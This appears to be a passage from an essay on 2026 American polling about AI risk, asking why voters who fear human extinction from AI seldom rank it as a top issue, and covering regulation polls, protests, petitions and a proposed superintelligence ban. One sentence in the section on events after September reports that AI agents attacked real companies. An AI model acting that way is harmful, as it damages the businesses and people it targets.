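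In the poll, expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter considered it a top issue. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue, so only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who ranked AI as a top issue came from the remaining 73% of voters, which is 5% or 6% of that group. These numbers are small and rounded, so the two rates could easily be the same.

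The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", which goes too far, because people who can name only two issues may care about many others.

### Why so few of them rank it

Some people probably gave the answer without much conviction. A quarter of Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, but that concern is unlikely to affect how they vote. If many of the 27% had never thought about AI and extinction before the pollster asked, that would explain why their answer has little connection to their priorities.

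People's continued use of AI is poor evidence that their fears are insincere, although SmarterArticles sees it as a sign of weak belief. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey of October 2025, 53% of respondents thought AI likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But one person giving up chatbots does nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence, and many people who worry about climate change still drive to work.

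Jain and his colleagues prefer the explanation that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. Their poll offers slight support for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. In the same week, YouGov (2026) found that only 19% of Americans expected AI to affect their lives a great deal, while 38% expected it to have little or no effect. People who expect both a fatal AI disaster and no effect on their own lives probably think the disaster will come after their lifetimes or haven't connected the two ideas.

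The best evidence that distance matters comes from data centres, which people can see from the road. Ardent (2026) reported in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* that 30% of registered voters in Gallup's October survey rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Ardent also quotes Tamilla Triantoro, an associate professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac University, who said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". But data centres also differ from extinction in that residents can attend a planning meeting and sometimes stop construction, whereas they have no obvious place to go to stop a superintelligence.

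A sense of powerlessness is another plausible explanation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority of Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, even though most wanted strict limits on it. Fox News found that voters had little confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. People who think superhuman AI is inevitable and that the government couldn't manage it have little reason to base their vote on the issue. None of these surveys shows whether the people who feel most helpless are the ones who leave AI off their list, so this remains a reasonable guess.

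In a July 2026 survey, Puck (2026) asked voters to name the two most important issues facing the country. Of those surveyed, 45% named the cost of living, 30% political corruption, and 4% AI. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote. Families that can't pay for groceries are unlikely to spend much time thinking about risks ten years away.

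Some people who worry about AI may also have chosen an economic answer. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks. A voter like Theusch could reasonably choose "jobs and the economy" from Puck's list, as 22% did, so the 4% is an underestimate of how many people care about AI in some way. This doesn't apply much to worry about extinction, which no other option on the list obviously covers.

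Finally, neither party owns the issue. Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters generally trust it more to handle that issue, as Americans have often trusted Democrats more on health care. AP-NORC's September poll showed that neither party has that advantage on AI, and the Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies. A voter who cares about AI can't easily tell which candidate to reward. This may help explain why people don't vote on AI, but it can't fully explain why they rank it so low. Puck asked about issues facing the country rather than reasons for voting, and AI still came in at 4%.

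### Climate change and nuclear war

The same gap has appeared with other dangers. In *Climate Change: US Public Opinion* (2017), a review of American research on global warming, Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin found that concern had not risen meaningfully in two decades, although the scientific evidence had grown stronger, and that Americans ranked government action on it among their lowest priorities. In Puck's survey the environment and climate change together got 6%, only 2 points more than AI. By this measure AI is already close to an issue that has had large campaign groups, annual summits and decades of news coverage.

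Research on climate change also suggests that urgent problems can lower an issue's priority without making people stop believing in it. Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the pandemic, and found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). The cost of living may likewise keep AI off people's list of top issues without reducing their fear of it.

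Nuclear war is a closer match to AI, because it could kill nearly everyone and most people had no direct experience of it. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the surveys of the time in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). The typical American thought a nuclear war somewhat unlikely, expected to die if one happened, seldom worried about it, favoured a mutual freeze on weapons, and did nothing to achieve it. This is also a fair description of American opinion about AI in 2026, except that the policy people favour is safety standards rather than a freeze.

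A movement can become very large even if the typical worried person stays at home. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. They were a tiny minority of those who feared nuclear war, but the demonstration was one of the largest in American history. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze had some advantages over campaigners on AI risk, though. Everybody knew nuclear weapons existed and worked, and "freeze" was a short, simple demand.

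### After September and at the midterms

Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried in June that only a crisis would make voters rank AI higher. Over the next three months, AI agents attacked real companies and Coxon's warning led the news. If alarming news were enough to change voters' priorities, AI should have moved up their rankings by November.

There is no clean test of whether it did, because the polls before and after September used different questions. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote. This is not directly comparable with The Argument's 6%, because people in the October survey could name many issues, which makes being picked mean much less. The economy was named by 85%, the cost of living by 84%, health care by 69% and the war with Iran by 64%. AI was the lowest of the five results that Ardent reported.

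Still, 35% of adults were willing to say that AI mattered to their vote, so the 4% and 6% figures don't mean that everyone else was indifferent. AI seems to be a common concern that almost nobody puts first.

PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining voters, roughly three in ten, were split among all other issues, including health care, immigration, Iran and AI.

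Data centres were the part of AI that did matter at the polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans who opposed them still voted Republican, so even this much stronger feeling didn't override party loyalty. Much of the opposition concerns electricity bills, so these voters weren't necessarily afraid of extinction.

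SmarterArticles has a weaker argument for low salience. Gallup's March 2026 survey of 16 national worries did not include AI, which SmarterArticles takes as a sign that people weren't volunteering it. But respondents can't choose a worry that isn't on the list, so the omission shows what Gallup thought worth asking about and is only slight evidence about the public.

People in Congress had a similar impression at the time. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. The Argument's and Puck's numbers suggest the staff were about right on AI in general, but the exit polls suggest they underestimated how much data centres mattered to voters.

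### What people say they want

Americans want much more caution with AI than its low ranking might suggest. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Ninety-one percent thought it was important for the United States to establish guardrails, including 74% who thought it was very important.

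People agree less on whether AI development should stop. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News likewise found that most Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

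Politico's September poll seems to disagree. In it, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% favoured carrying on. The likeliest explanation for the higher number is that people had no option to slow down, so some who would have chosen it settled for a pause. Support rises again when a pollster asks only whether people support a pause:

| Pollster | Date | What people could choose | Support for a halt |
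|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Four options, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | Pausing or carrying on | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |

The three questions also differ in wording and date, so the number of options may not explain the whole range. The phrase "good enough" makes a pause sound painless, and the institute itself wants a pause. A campaigner who says that most Americans want to halt AI and a lobbyist who says that most don't can both cite a real poll. The safest reading is that about three-quarters of Americans want companies to slow down or stop, and that slowing is more popular than stopping when it is an option.

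Most people favor caution even when polls raise competition with China. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters surveyed in December 2025 preferred careful development to manage the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

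Some people want these safeguards without fearing extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 27% of Americans were not concerned about human survival or had no opinion, but only 14% did not support safety standards. So at least 13% must support the standards without being concerned about survival, and the true share could be higher.

Support for regulation was also high before the September warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. About three-quarters also wanted employers,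 companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to make decisions about people or evaluate them. People can have reasons to support such a rule that are unrelated to superintelligence, such as having been turned down for a job by a computer.

Campaigners who worry about extinction can build a majority for regulation without persuading everyone that AI poses that risk. But that majority may be satisfied with measures that don't address it. A law on disclosure, for example, would please many of these voters and do nothing about a system that its makers can't control.

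Survey respondents can also support safety standards without giving anything up. Quinnipiac's question mentions slower development as a downside, but many respondents already thought development was too fast and may have seen the delay as a benefit. Quinnipiac didn't ask whether they would accept a later cure for a disease or a smaller pension. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, made a similar point about voters who said they would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. Their answer depends on how much money they have in mind, and most haven't worked that out.

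Voters are less sure who should regulate AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, and the companies came fourth. Balara found little agreement on the question. A government faces little pressure to pass any particular bill when most people want it to act but few trust it to act well.

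### Marches, petitions and money

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the march, and PauseAI called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that each protest the group holds is bigger than the last.

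SmarterArticles treats the march's turnout of 300 as the most exact measure of the gap between what people believe and what they do. It also writes that after the September warnings "nothing happened". The march can't support that claim, because it took place more than six months before the warnings, in a different country from most of the polls. It does show that the movement was very small at the start of 2026. The article appeared on 12 October, about five weeks after Coxon resigned, which is not long to organise a mass movement.

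Petitions, which take only a minute to sign, have drawn more people. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause collected more than 30,000 signatures, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence passed 100,000 within weeks. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so The Argument's 27% would be about 46 million people. Even if all 100,000 signatories were American voters, they would be about 0.2% of those 46 million.

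Anger may be more useful to organisers than fear. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues found in *Election Night's Alright for Fighting* (2011) that anger did more than anxiety to get Americans to take part in politics. In the Rutgers survey, the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The survey doesn't show what they were angry about, but data centres and lost jobs are more likely causes than the risk of extinction.

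Most of the political money on AI comes from people with a stake in the industry. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict AI rules, started with commitments of more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards (and is unrelated to Politico's pollster). These figures are a launch pledge and a single donation, so they don't show each side's total spending on the midterms. They are also weak evidence of public opinion, since a handful of donors can fund a campaign without much public demand for it.

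The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, is the most literal response in Congress to the extinction warning. It would ban superintelligence and pause frontier AI development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar announced the proposal on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and formally unveiled the bill on 23 September.

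The bill's pause on frontier development resembles the option that 30% chose in Quinnipiac's poll, where most people preferred something milder. Its ban on superintelligence could be more popular, because a voter who wants today's AI to improve slowly may still oppose building a system that far exceeds human abilities. That voter would have had to pick "slow down" in Quinnipiac's poll and so would seem to oppose the bill.
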